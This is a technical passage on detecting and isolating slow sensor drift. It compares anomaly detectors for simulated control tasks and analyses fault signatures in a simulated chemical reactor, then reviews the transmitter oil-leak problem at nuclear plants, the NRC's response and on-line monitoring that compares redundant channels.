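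Correlated noise still differs from sensor drift. The smudge on the lens would leave a lasting error of roughly constant size, but the noise in the test averages zero. A constant offset changes neither the number of peaks nor the correlation between readings, so only statistics of the level, such as the average or the maximum, could reveal it. Correlation also doesn't indicate a fault where normal readings are strongly correlated, as temperatures in a plant are.

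DEXTER's results on the older disturbances also need some caution. In the cart-pole task, it scored 0.72 to 0.76 on disturbances of about 1%, which Haider and colleagues had found harmless, but only 0.55 to 0.71 on severe versions of them. A detector that responded to the disturbance should score higher on the severe version. These scores compare steps before and after the fault in the same run, so part of the score on the mild disturbances may come from elapsed time, as in the fault-free lunar flights.

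### Two statistics in place of hundreds

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cuts DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor to two. The first is the average of the last ten readings. The second measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it, and equals s·exp(−d/w²), where d is the sum of the nine squared differences and s and w are constants. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM. The table gives AUROCs for noisy readings at the medium noise level.

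| Task and correlation | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, one-step | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Cart-pole, two-step | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Reacher, one-step | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, two-step | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Aljaafari and colleagues say the average is highly responsive to slow drifts, but they tested it with correlated noise and disturbed dynamics, not on a drifting sensor. Of the two statistics, only the average can respond to a constant offset, because the offset cancels in every difference that makes up d. A frozen sensor should be easier to notice. It gives d = 0 and the highest possible similarity, which would stand out unless normal readings also stay flat for ten steps.

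Correlation between readings limits the gain from averaging, as it does with the longer averaging windows. For an offset of 0.75σ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaging ten independent readings raises the alarm rate from 3.4% of samples to 42%. If neighbouring readings correlate at 0.95, the rate rises only to 3.9%. Ten steps are enough in a simulated robot task that lasts a few hundred steps, but in the chiller plant they cover 50 minutes.

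Aljaafari and colleagues summarise another 2025 method that, like PEDM, learns which next states are likely after each action. It sets its alarm limit by conformal prediction, which guarantees an error rate, but only on data like the calibration data. A slow offset would still produce transitions that look likely, for the same reason as with PEDM.

### Acting on the alarm

A detector's alarm helps only if a better controller can take over. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid RL-ES Control in Time-Varying Systems* describes a fallback of this kind for a particle accelerator. A learned policy controls the beam while the measured beam profiles resemble those from training. An autoencoder compresses each profile, and when the compressed profile's Mahalanobis distance from the training profiles becomes too large, control passes to extremum seeking, which needs no model of the machine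 and adjusts the settings by small trial changes. In the test, moving magnets produced profiles that were absent from the policy's training, and plots of the compressed profiles show these separated from the familiar ones.

The magnets had changed the beam itself, so the measured profiles were correct and the fallback controller could rely on them. If a sensor has drifted, a fallback that reads it would act on the same wrong value, so the lander's backup would also steer half a metre to the left of the pad.

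## A simulated reactor with catalyst decay, fouling and sensor drift

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If the plant has changed, the controller should keep using its readings and adapt, but if a sensor has drifted, the controller should stop using that sensor. Finding which sensor or part of the process caused an alarm is called isolation. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) lists failed sensors alongside catalyst deactivation and fouling (deposits on heat-transfer surfaces) as causes of real upsets, and describes isolation as considerably harder than raising the alarm.

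Pilario and Cao (2018), in *Canonical Variate Dissimilarity Analysis for Process Incipient Fault Detection*, simulated catalyst decay, fouling and sensor drift in one stirred tank, where a substance A turns into B and gives off heat. A controller adjusts the flow of coolant through a jacket around the tank to keep it at a set temperature.

### The reactor and its ten faults

Let C be the concentration of A in the tank, T the tank's temperature, J the jacket's temperature and F the coolant flow. The subscript "in" marks the incoming feed or coolant. With the published parameters filled in and the random noise left out, the balances for substance A, heat in the tank and heat in the jacket are

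dC/dt = (Q/V)(Cᵢₙ − C) − αkC

dT/dt = (Q/V)(Tᵢₙ − T) + 200αkC − 4.67β(T − J)

dJ/dt = (F/10)(Jᵢₙ − J) + 70β(T − J).

The feed flow Q is 100 litres a minute, the volume V is 150 litres, and time is in minutes. The reaction speed k = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ · e^(−10,000/T) rises steeply with temperature. The factor α is the catalyst's activity, and β is the jacket's ability to transfer heat. Both equal 1 in a new plant.

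Seven instruments record Cᵢₙ, Tᵢₙ, Jᵢₙ, C, T, J and F once a minute. Faults 1 and 2 make α and β decay exponentially, and fault 3 combines them. Faults 4 to 10 each add a steady ramp to one of the seven variables, in the order listed. Pilario and Cao call all seven ramps sensor drifts, but Pilario's public description of the simulator, *Feedback-controlled CSTR Process for Fault Simulation*, distinguishes ramps in sensor bias from ramps in the input disturbances. Faults 4 to 6, which affect the three incoming quantities, may therefore be real changes in the feed or coolant that the instruments measure correctly.

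### How soon the alarms came

Pilario and Cao's method, canonical variate dissimilarity analysis (CVDA), checks whether the latest readings follow from the ones before. It takes all seven variables over five minutes and the four output variables (C, T, J and F) over the next five. From normal data, it finds combinations of the earlier readings that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the later ones. If zₚ and z_f are the earlier and later values of such a pair, scaled to variance 1, and ρ is their normal correlation, the score is

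D = the sum over pairs of (z_f − ρzₚ)²/(1 − ρ²).

They kept eight pairs and set the limit so that 0.1% of normal samples should exceed it. Each run lasted 20 hours, with the fault starting after 200 minutes, and they averaged the results of 250 runs per fault. An alarm counted once five samples in a row had crossed the limit. The table compares D with the faster of the two older scores, T² and Q, from ordinary canonical variate analysis (CVA). The last column gives the size of the fault at D's average delay.

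| Fault | D, hours | Faster of T² and Q, hours | Size at D's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catalyst decay | 1.46 | 2.74 | 4.3% of activity lost |
| 2: fouling | 1.59 | 2.63 | 9.1% of heat transfer lost |
| 3: both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 4.5% and 8.8% |
| 4: feed concentration | 1.44 | 2.00 | 0.086 mol/L |
| 5: feed temperature | 2.50 | 2.82 | 7.5 K |
| 6: coolant inlet temperature | 2.19 | 2.90 | 6.6 K |
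| 7: tank concentration | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.009 mol/L |
| 8: tank temperature | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.1 K |
| 9: jacket temperature | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.6 K |
| 10: coolant flow | 2.37 | 3.38 | 14 L/min |

D's false-alarm rate was between 0.6% and 1.1%, several times the planned rate. Most false alarms came when the simulator abruptly changed the feed or coolant conditions, which it did every hour. Two other methods, which summarised the readings over 120-minute windows, did much worse on drift. One of them, DISSIM, did not produce five alarms in a row on any of the seven ramps.

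The faults are slow only relative to the 20-hour simulation. The tank thermometer drifts by 0.05 K a minute, or 72 K a day, about 5,000 times faster than the chiller thermometer's 0.025°F a day. D would probably lose much of its lead at a realistic rate because, as with a CUSUM chart of residuals, its prediction from earlier readings cancels most of an offset that those readings already contain. Only the part of the offset that breaks the usual relations between instruments would remain.

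Pilario and Cao did not test PCA on this reactor, but Liu and Liu (2019), in *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC*, tested it on a temperature sensor in another plant with feedback control, a water-cooled air-conditioning system in Singapore. A single PCA model flagged 10.8% of 1,032 samples with a drift of 2.5°C. Separate models for three operating conditions, defined by the machines running, the season and the working hours, flagged 69.3%.

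For a constant offset of about 1°C, the shares were 7.4% and 98.2%. The drift result may be lower because the drifting sensor also interfered with the choice of model. With the constant offset, 1,013 samples matched one of the three models, but with the drift only 800 did. Liu and Liu added both faults to recorded data, so the air-conditioning system never reacted to them.

### What the loop does to the drifting reading

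Pilario and Cao's controller has integral action, meaning that it adds up the difference between the reading and the setpoint over time and keeps changing the coolant flow until the difference is zero. As with the chiller, a thermometer that reads b too high leaves the tank b colder than the setpoint. While the offset is still growing, a small difference remains because the flow has to keep rising. If the controller's published gain of 1.0 is in L/min per kelvin and its integral time of 0.2 is in minutes, a drift of 0.05 K a minute leaves a difference of only about 0.02 K, which is the only sign of the drift in that thermometer's readings.

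The trace appears in the other instruments' readings. Pilario, Cao and Shafiee's follow-up on the same reactor, *Mixed Kernel Canonical Variate Dissimilarity Analysis for Incipient Fault Monitoring*, gives a setpoint of 430 K and a tank concentration of 0.1 mol/L. A feed of 1 mol/L reproduces that concentration. If the feed and coolant both enter at 350 K, a value chosen here for illustration, the balances give the following steady-state values.

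| Cause | True tank temperature, K | Thermometer, K | Concentration, mol/L | Jacket, K | Coolant flow, L/min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 430 | 0.1044 | 415.8 | 150.6 |
| Thermometer 1 K too high | 429 | 430 | 0.1095 | 414.8 | 152.8 |
| Fouling, β down 6.6% | 430 | 430 | 0.1044 | 414.8 | 152.9 |
| Catalyst decay, α down 5.3% | 430 | 430 | 0.1095 | 416.0 | 148.7 |
| Decay of 5.3%, fouling of 7.5% | 430 | 430 | 0.1095 | 414.8 | 151.3 |

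The reaction runs more slowly in the cooler tank, so the concentration of unreacted A rises by 5%. This may be how D detected the thermometer's drift so early. At the time of the alarm, the true concentration had risen by about 0.006 mol/L. That is not much less than the concentration analyser's drift when D detected it, which was 0.009 mol/L.

A thermometer that drifts downward is more dangerous than one that drifts upward, because the loop then heats the tank. Near 430 K, each extra kelvin speeds up the reaction by about 5.5%, which releases more heat. The coolant flow is limited to 200 L/min, and an upward drift can reach that limit too. At an offset of 10 K, the settled flow would be about 171 L/min before any disturbance in the feed. Pilario and colleagues' follow-up used a drift of 0.01 K a minute, which reaches 10 K in a run. They report that the coolant flow oscillates as the controller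 saturates, and by then the fault is easy to see.

### Causes that give the same readings

Without a concentration analyser in the tank, a thermometer that reads 1 K too high is hard to tell from a 6.6% loss of heat transfer. Both faults give the same tank reading and jacket temperature, and their coolant flows differ by less than 0.1 L/min. The tank with the faulty thermometer runs 1 K colder, so it generates about 104,000 fewer calories a minute, but the feed also absorbs 100,000 fewer in warming to the tank's temperature. The jacket therefore has almost the same amount of heat to remove as before.

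The shape of the change over time doesn't separate fouling from sensor drift either. *A Multiple-Input Multiple-Output Cepstrum* (2018), which studies fouling in a similar reactor, distinguishes fouling whose thermal resistance levels off from fouling whose resistance grows linearly. The temperature difference between tank and jacket is the heat flow multiplied by the resistance, so linear fouling lowers the jacket temperature at a constant rate, just as steady sensor drift lowers the reading.

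An analyser for the tank concentration separates this pair, since fouling leaves the concentration unchanged. It also makes it possible to estimate the tank's temperature in three ways without its thermometer:

- The reaction estimate finds the temperature at which fresh catalyst would produce the measured concentration.
- The heat-transfer estimate is J + F(J − Jᵢₙ)/700, which assumes a clean jacket.
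- The heat-balance estimate is Tᵢₙ + 200(Cᵢₙ − C) − (F/Q)(J − Jᵢₙ). Neither α nor β appears in it, so it stays correct however old the catalyst and jacket are.

| Cause | Thermometer, K | Reaction estimate, K | Heat-transfer estimate, K | Heat-balance estimate, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1 K too high | 430 | 429 | 429 | 429 |
| Fouling of 6.6% | 430 | 430 | 429 | 430 |
| Catalyst decay of 5.3% | 430 | 429 | 430 | 430 |
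| Decay of 5.3%, fouling of 7.5% | 430 | 429 | 428.9 | 430 |
| Coolant flow meter 1% too high | 430 | 430 | 430.1 | 429 |

In an old reactor, where the catalyst has decayed and the jacket has fouled, the temperature estimate depends on the heat balance. The estimate shifts by about 1 K if the coolant flow meter is off by 1% or the concentration analyser is off by 0.005 mol/L. Averaging the readings would not remove these offsets.

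Different faults can give exactly the same readings. A tank thermometer that reads 1 K too high produces the same seven settled readings as a feed thermometer that reads 1 K too low combined with a 5.3% loss of catalyst activity and a 6.6% loss of heat transfer in the jacket. This happens because the three balances can determine only three unknowns, and there are more than three possible faults. Catalyst decay and jacket fouling are normal ageing, so the three-fault combination requires only one bad instrument.

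A second thermometer in the tank would settle the matter by reading 429 K, provided it had not drifted too. Without one, a change of load can help. The gap between the tank reading and the jacket temperature is

T_read − J = b + heat removed/(β · UA),

where UA is the heat-transfer coefficient of a clean jacket. Plotted against the heat removed, the gap forms a straight line. A sensor offset moves the whole line up or down, while fouling makes it steeper. At full load, both faults widen the gap to 15.2 K. At half load, the gap is 8.1 K with the thermometer offset and 7.6 K with fouling. This test needs no new instrument, but the fault must stay nearly constant while the load changes. An offset in the jacket thermometer would also move the line, so the test can only narrow the cause down to one of the two thermometers.

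### Contribution plots and reconstruction

Engineers who use PCA commonly isolate faults with a contribution plot. SPE, the PCA score for departures from the usual correlations, is the sum of the sensors' squared residuals, x̃₁² + x̃₂² + …, and the plot shows which term is largest. Each residual mixes all the readings, so a fault in one sensor also raises the terms of healthy ones, a weakness called smearing. In the earlier example with two correlated thermometers and a flow meter, a drift of b in one thermometer gives both thermometers a contribution of b²/4.

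Reconstruction instead calculates the largest fall in SPE that correcting one sensor's reading could produce. For sensor i, the correction is x̃ᵢ/cᵢᵢ and the fall is x̃ᵢ²/cᵢᵢ, where cᵢᵢ is that sensor's diagonal entry in I − PPᵀ. Cartocci and colleagues explain that if a single sensor is faulty and the normal variation is negligible, correcting any other sensor cannot produce a larger fall. A contribution plot does not guarantee that the faulty sensor has the largest contribution, even when the fault is large.

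The falls can be equal, though, as they are in the thermometer example. This always happens when the model has discarded only one direction, because it then contains a single relation among the sensors. If that relation breaks, something is wrong, but any sensor in it could be the cause.

On the reactor, the guarantee fails for a different reason. It assumes that only the faulty sensor's reading changes. But when the tank thermometer drifts by 1 K, the feedback loop keeps its reading normal, and the other output readings (concentration, jacket temperature and coolant flow) all change. Both methods would therefore tend to identify one of these three accurate instruments as faulty.

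Predicting each sensor from the others doesn't help much if the prediction is fitted to normal data. The loop holds the tank at 430 K apart from short transients, so the data contain almost no information about how the other readings change with tank temperature. A regression would learn to predict 430 K in all conditions, which would match the drifted thermometer's reading. The heat-balance estimate gives 429 K because it is calculated from physics rather than fitted to these data. An engineer could supply the missing information by varying the setpoint while the thermometer is known to be accurate.

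Yoon and MacGregor (2000) compared causal models with correlation-based models on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and found that they have complementary strengths and weaknesses. Chiang and Braatz, in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, likewise see an inherent limit on how well purely data-driven methods can diagnose faults.

Smoothing the isolation over time doesn't solve the problem. Cartocci and colleagues keep a running score for each aircraft sensor. At every sample, the sensor with the largest index gains 0.01 and each of the others loses 0.005, and the method declares a fault when a score reaches 0.2. A sensor's score therefore tends to grow if that sensor has the largest index in more than a third of samples. This filter greatly reduced false alarms caused by momentary errors. On the reactor, the ranking would be wrong in the same way at every sample,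 so a healthy sensor's score would keep rising. The aircraft test couldn't show this because they added the offsets to recorded flights, so the autopilot never responded to them.

In *Incipient Fault Detection, Diagnosis, and Prognosis using Canonical Variate Dissimilarity Analysis*, Pilario, Cao and Shafiee (2019) extend CVDA with contribution maps, which show where a fault's effects appear and how they grow. For the drifting thermometer, such a map would probably show the effects correctly, but an engineer would still have to trace them back to the cause.

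### Signatures of known faults

One way to trace a deviation back to its fault is to record what each fault looks like. In *Fault diagnosis with multivariate statistical models part I*, Yoon and MacGregor (2001) argue that statistical methods are weak at isolating faults because ordinary operating data is non-causal, so they add data on past faults. They give each fault a steady-state signature, which is the direction in which the readings have shifted once the plant settles. This direction stays roughly the same as the fault grows, as long as the fault is small. An engineer compares a new deviation with the stored directions and picks the closest.

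The table of settled values gives the signature of each fault. Upward thermometer drift raises the concentration, lowers the jacket temperature and raises the coolant flow. Fouling also lowers the jacket temperature and raises the coolant flow, but it doesn't change the concentration. Catalyst decay raises the concentration and lowers the coolant flow. The three faults are easy to tell apart with the concentration analyser. Without it, thermometer drift and fouling are hard to distinguish, because the coolant flow rises by 2.27 L/min for every kelvin the jacket cools under drift and by 2.32 L/min under fouling, and ordinary noise would hide that difference.

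A downward drift, the kind that overheats the tank, is easier to recognise. It lowers the concentration, warms the jacket and reduces the coolant flow, as if the catalyst had become more active and the jacket cleaner. Ageing doesn't do that, so the thermometer is a likely cause unless someone has just renewed the catalyst or cleaned the jacket.

Recognising faults by their signatures requires labelled examples. *Quantum Computing Assisted Deep Learning for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) trains a classifier on labelled records of normal operation, thermometer drift, catalyst decay and fouling in a similar closed-loop reactor. A simulator can supply any number of such records, but a real plant may never have recorded a drift whose cause someone later confirmed. The four labels also don't cover a faulty flow meter or two faults at once.

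### Methods for a plant that wanders

Cointegration, a method from econometrics, deals with readings that have no fixed average. Two or more such readings are cointegrated if some weighted sum of them has a stable average, and a chart of that sum can detect small drifts. Suppose the temperature of the incoming coolant, Jᵢₙ, changes with the weather. To hold the tank at 430 K, the controller raises the coolant flow, F, by about 2.29 L/min for each kelvin that Jᵢₙ rises, so F − 2.29Jᵢₙ stays nearly constant. A 1 K drift in the tank thermometer raises that sum by 2.26 L/min. On a chart of the flow alone, the same rise would look like the controller's response to coolant about 1 K warmer.

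Cointegration assumes a fixed linear relation between the quantities. In this reactor, 5 K of warming raises the flow by almost 1 L/min more than the linear rule predicts, which looks like a thermometer drift of 0.4 K. Fouling of 6.6% raises the sum by nearly the same amount as that drift, so the sum doesn't isolate the fault either. Cointegration removes the effect of the weather but doesn't show whether the sensor or the plant has changed.

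Slow-feature analysis finds the combinations of readings that change most slowly. A static index measures how far these combinations have moved from their usual level, and a dynamic index measures how fast they are changing. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) treats persistent alarms on both indices as a real fault. If only the static index keeps alarming and the dynamic index returns to normal, the plant has moved to a new operating condition that its controllers can handle. One test fault caused a step change in cooling-water flow. The control loop compensated for the change, and slow-feature analysis classified the fault as a normal change of condition.

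A slow thermometer drift would probably be classified the same way. The jacket temperature and coolant flow move away from their usual levels, as they do with fouling, but too slowly for the dynamic index to respond. The classification is roughly right for fouling for a while, because the controller really is holding the tank at 430 K, but it is wrong for thermometer drift from the start, because the tank's true temperature has changed.

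### Trend for the sensor, scatter for the process

In *Autoencoder-based detector for distinguishing process anomaly and sensor failure*, Lee, Chang and Ho (2024) address the isolation problem. They report that their method outperformed benchmark methods in simulations and in a study of semiconductor assembly, and that it identified sensor failures even when normal readings varied widely.

Chang's 2022 thesis, *Autoencoder-based Dynamic Control Limits for Process and Sensor Anomaly Detection*, describes the same idea in detail. The method splits each sensor's record into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder. One autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal trends and another normal remainders. Each has alarm limits three standard deviations above and below its normal reconstruction error. A trend alarm means a technician should check or replace the sensor, and a remainder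 alarm means the machine needs maintenance.

This relies on Chang's stated assumption that a faulty sensor drifts in one direction, while a faulty process becomes more variable. Lee and colleagues give the example of bearing wear, which makes vibration signals vary more over time. The rule seems reasonable for rotating machinery.

The method fails in the reactor. Catalyst decay and fouling produce smooth trends with little extra scatter, so a technician following the method would check the concentration analyser, the jacket thermometer and the flow meter, all of which are healthy. A drifting tank thermometer would produce trends in the same three records but not in its own, so the technician would again check those three instruments instead of the faulty one.

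Chang's simulations couldn't reveal this problem because they build in the assumption. In the more realistic simulation, the recorded value is the sum of a process term with drift λ, a sensor term with drift η, and noise. The trend in the record depends only on λ + η, so a faster process drift would look exactly like a faster sensor drift. The simulation avoids this ambiguity by making process faults raise the scatter and sensor faults raise η.

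The simpler simulation has large drifts. For a channel with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the mildest drift reaches 2.2σ after 1,000 samples and the strongest reaches 17σ. Good results on this simulation would be weak evidence of performance on offsets below 1σ.

### Retraining on recent data

Chang's method also retrains itself. It stores each window of readings that raises no alarm as healthy data, and after five such windows it refits the autoencoders and updates the limits. Retraining keeps the false-alarm rate down as the plant ages, but the method, like any refitted detector, learns to treat a drift that stays below the limits as healthy.

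As a simplified example, suppose a chart alarms when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the average of its training data, and an engineer adds every new reading to that data. If the sensor has drifted steadily throughout the record and we ignore noise, the readings are spread evenly between the starting value and the latest one. The latest reading is then √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations above the average, however fast or long the sensor has drifted. Noise widens the limits further, so the drift alone can never bring a typical reading to three standard deviations.

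A long healthy record from before the drift helps only while it is more than about 2.2 times as long as the drifting part. Once the ratio falls below that, the chart's limits widen faster than the offset grows. Discarding old data makes the problem worse, as it does for a moving reference window.

In the reactor, a retrained model would also learn new relations between instruments, such as a tank temperature of 430 K with a concentration of 0.1095 mol/L. It would then treat as normal the one relation that distinguished thermometer drift from fouling. The engineer can prevent this by keeping a fixed copy of the model from the last trusted calibration and running it alongside the retrained one. A growing disagreement between the two would show that something has changed since that calibration, although fouling and catalyst decay would cause it too.

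## Pressure transmitters in nuclear plants

An engineer who suspects a sensor needs evidence that doesn't come from that sensor. Nuclear plants routinely collect such evidence. They usually measure the same pressure with several transmitters, and during refueling shutdowns technicians calibrate them by applying a known pressure and comparing it with the reading. Even so, in the 1980s one family of transmitters drifted for years before the industry understood why.

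### Transmitters that lost their oil

A pressure transmitter turns pressure into an electrical signal. Plants also use them to measure flow and water level, which they calculate from the difference between two pressures. In the models that the US manufacturer Rosemount supplied to nuclear plants, the pressure pushes on an outer diaphragm, and sealed-in oil transmits that pressure to a sensing diaphragm inside. Several of these transmitters failed at the Millstone 3 reactor between March and October 1987. Rosemount traced the failures to a glass-to-metal seal that let the oil leak out very slowly.

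The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1990) warned all reactor operators about leaking transmitters in Bulletin 90-01, which lists sustained drift as the earliest symptom during normal operation. Later the transmitter responds slowly, its noise changes, and it may no longer cover its full range. Nobody could confirm the leak without destroying the sealed module.

Neither early symptom is obvious in a plant that runs at constant pressure. A drift of a few pounds per square inch (psi) leaves the reading at an ordinary value, and a slow transmitter shows a steady pressure correctly. But if the pressure is falling by 10 psi a second and the transmitter takes about 5 seconds to respond, the reading is about 50 psi too high and a low-pressure shutdown comes about 5 seconds late. A slow transmitter also smooths out small fluctuations in its signal, so a detector that looks for sudden movement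 would tend to rate it healthier than its neighbours, as Blakely's detector did with the frozen sensor.

Rosemount had confirmed about 91 failures from oil loss by March 1990, and the true number may have been higher. According to an NRC inspection summary (1994), from about August 1984 to December 1988 Rosemount did not tell all its customers about the oil loss, an apparent violation of the reporting rules.

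### What the regulator asked for

The 1990 bulletin covered Rosemount Model 1153 Series B, Model 1153 Series D and Model 1154 transmitters made before 11 July 1989, when the company improved its manufacturing. Operators had 120 days to find every such transmitter in a safety-related system. The NRC asked them to remove transmitters from the worst manufacturing lots from the systems that shut down the reactor or start its emergency equipment. They also had to check past calibration records, for example the last three, for signs of oil loss, and then monitor the remaining transmitters for sustained drift, sluggish response and changes in noise.

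Three records are weak evidence of a trend, because if a healthy transmitter's drift were random, its last three shifts would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The size of the shifts also matters, and plants could compare it with Rosemount's published drift criteria.

Rosemount had also proposed prioritizing transmitters by operating pressure and time in service. In 1990 the NRC thought the evidence was too weak, but it changed its mind after an industry survey and an analysis by Brookhaven National Laboratory. In a supplement to the bulletin, the NRC (1992) reports that high operating pressure was the strongest factor in oil loss, followed by time in service. Many failures had occurred outside the suspect lots, and Rosemount had confirmed about 50 more since the first bulletin.

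The supplement measures exposure in psi-months, the operating pressure multiplied by the months in service. The threshold was 60,000 or 130,000 psi-months, depending on the transmitter's range. A transmitter at 2,250 psi, typical of a pressurised-water reactor, reaches these levels after about 27 and 58 months. At 1,000 psi, typical of a boiling-water reactor, it reaches them after 60 and 130 months. Transmitters with less than 60,000 psi-months failed more often than those with more, probably because most of the leaky ones had failed and left service before reaching that exposure.

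Operators could either replace an affected transmitter or check it at the intervals in the table.

| Normal pressure | Shutdown and emergency systems | Other safety-related systems |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,500 psi | Monthly | Quarterly |
| 500 to 1,500 psi, boiling-water reactor | Monthly until the threshold | At least every 24 months until the threshold |
| 500 to 1,500 psi, pressurised-water reactor | At least every 24 months until the threshold | At least every 24 months until the threshold |
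| 500 psi or less | Optional | Optional |

Above 1,500 psi, the checks continued for the life of the transmitter, though an operator could justify a longer interval between checks once the transmitter had passed the threshold. The NRC set no single figure for acceptable drift, but it required measurements accurate enough to compare with Rosemount's criteria and suggested two methods. An operator could track how the zero and the span (the response across the range) shifted between calibrations, or measure a working transmitter's output with a calibrated instrument and compare it with the other channels on the same pressure.

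### Comparing four channels

Comparing channels later became its own method, called on-line monitoring. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a company in Knoxville, Tennessee, wrote the version that US plants now use. The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reviews this version and describes its basic steps. Software collects the readings of all transmitters that measure the same pressure, averages them and flags any transmitter that deviates from the average by more than a set limit.

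Suppose four channels measure a pressure p, and channel i has an offset bᵢ. Its deviation from the average is

dᵢ = (p + bᵢ) − (p + b̄) = bᵢ − b̄,

where b̄ is the average of the four offsets. The pressure cancels. If only one channel drifts, by b, the average moves by b/4. The drifting channel then stands 3b/4 above the average, and the other three stand b/4 below it.

In PCA monitoring terms, the average is the one retained direction and the deviations are the residual, so SPE is the sum of the squared deviations, here 3b²/4. The engineer doesn't need training data to find that direction, because all four instruments measure the same thing. For the same reason, the relation still holds when the season or operating conditions change.

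A feedback loop can't mask the drift either. If the drifting channel controls the pressure, the true pressure and the other three readings fall by b, but the drifting channel still deviates from the four-channel average by 3b/4 and the others by −b/4. In the simulated reactor, the loop made accurate instruments look faulty because each instrument measured a different quantity.

With two channels, operators can detect a disagreement but can't tell which channel is wrong, as with the chiller and pipe thermometers. With four, they can tell only if most of the channels are right.

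| Channels that drift by b | Average moves by | Deviation of drifting channels | Deviation of accurate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b/4 | 3b/4 | −b/4 |
| 2 | b/2 | b/2 | −b/2 |
| 3 | 3b/4 | b/4 | −3b/4 |
| 4 | b | 0 | None left |

With three drifting channels, the software flags the only accurate one.

The average is uncertain because it is calculated from the instruments under test. If a plant tolerates an offset of 1% of a transmitter's span, the limit on a channel's deviation from the average can be at most 0.75%. The other channels also have small offsets. If these are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25% of span, they can move the drifting channel's deviation by about 0.2% either way (two standard deviations), so a limit near 0.5% would be safer. Neither averaging over time nor a CUSUM of the deviations removes these offsets.

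Plants that adopt the AMS method must also run a second calculation, called parity space, which gives less weight to channels that disagree with the rest. Once a single drifting channel has lost its influence on the estimate, its deviation grows from 3b/4 to the full drift, b, which makes it easier to detect. If three of the four channels have drifted together, parity space would make the drift harder to detect, because the accurate channel loses its weight.

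### A drift that all four share

If all four channels drift by b, every deviation from their average is zero. The four deviations always add up to zero, so they contain only three independent numbers and leave out the drift shared by all four channels. Longer records and better statistics cannot recover that shared drift from the deviations.

The NRC staff raised this objection when they reviewed the AMS method, and the oil leaks make it serious. Four transmitters on the same pressure often come from the same manufacturer and have the same time in service, so one defect could affect them all. The drift would be completely hidden only if all four leaked at the same rate. If their offsets were 1, 2, 3 and 4 psi, their deviations from the average would be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 psi. An engineer could see that something was wrong, but the channel with the smallest offset would look as bad as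 the one with the largest.

AMS replied with a comparison of on-line monitoring and the next scheduled calibration for hundreds of transmitters. The two disagreed in a few cases, none of them because of a shared drift. Sizewell B, a British reactor that has used on-line monitoring for many fuel cycles, had found no sign of shared drift either. Three drift studies based on manual calibration records, one covering 41 reactors, found that transmitters drifted randomly, with no preferred direction.

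This suggests that shared drift is rare but cannot rule it out. If the comparison had covered 100 groups of transmitters and found no shared drift, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per group, with 95% confidence. Past records also provide little information about a new manufacturing fault.

The NRC therefore relied on what it calls a backstop, which requires technicians to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group within a set period, even if the channels agree. Suppose all four transmitters in a group have drifted by b. Calibrating the first reveals an error of b, and since the channels agreed beforehand, the other three must be off by about b too. If the technicians missed this and corrected only the first transmitter, it would read 3b/4 below the average, and the software would flag it even though it was the only accurate channel.

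A shared drift still grows undetected between calibrations. At 0.05% of span a month, it would reach 1.2% in two years. Each plant analyses its own records and has to set a shorter backstop for groups that seem more prone to shared drift, but a fault that does not appear in those records would not lead to a shorter one.

In the meantime, another kind of instrument can provide an independent estimate of the pressure, as the heat balance did for the reactor's thermometer. The pressuriser of a pressurised-water reactor holds steam and boiling water together, so the temperature there determines the pressure. Near 2,250 psi, each degree Fahrenheit corresponds to about 16 psi. On transmitters with a span of 800 psi, a shared offset of 1% is 8 psi, so the thermometer would have to be accurate to better than half a degree to reveal it.

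### What the calibrations found

Most transmitters need no adjustment when they are calibrated. Records from the McGuire plant showed that about 10% of transmitters needed adjusting after a fuel cycle. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* similarly reports that more than 90% stay within their acceptance criteria for one cycle. It adds that calibration can cause faults, because a pressure surge can damage a transmitter and technicians can leave air trapped in the line or restore the instrument wrongly.

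Manual calibration is nevertheless the best test of a drift detector, because the applied pressure doesn't depend on any of the instruments in question. At Sizewell B, both programmes ran at the same time, which allowed AMS to compare them:

- The two methods gave the same result for 81.8% of calibrations.
- On-line monitoring flagged the transmitter but calibration found no significant drift in 17.7%.
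- Calibration found a fault that on-line monitoring had missed in about 0.5%.

The first figure is a poor measure of detection, because if 10% of transmitters need adjusting, a monitor that never raised an alarm would agree with calibration 90% of the time. The third figure is more useful. On-line monitoring would have caught about 95% of out-of-tolerance transmitters if 10% were out of tolerance, but 75% if only 2% were. The McGuire rate may not apply to Sizewell B, so the true share caught is uncertain.

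False alarms were also common. At the 10% rate, the monitor would flag about 27 of every 100 transmitters, and about 18 of those would be healthy. That would be intolerable in a control room, but here a false alarm leads only to a calibration that the technicians would have done anyway under the old schedule, and the other 73 transmitters need no visit.

AMS argues that the missed 0.5% is acceptable because calibrating every transmitter would have caused more errors than that. The NRC accepted this argument and found that most disagreements in the wider data probably came from manual calibration mistakes. AMS sells the method and collected the evidence itself, so independent evidence would be stronger, although NRC staff did audit the supporting documents.

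### Checks at one operating pressure

A reactor holds its pressure nearly constant for months, so comparing channels during normal operation checks them at only one point in their range. Suppose a transmitter reads correctly at the normal pressure of 2,250 psi but overstates every change in pressure by 2%. At 1,850 psi, where a low-pressure shutdown might occur, it reads 8 psi too low. A record of normal operation would show no deviation, however long it was.

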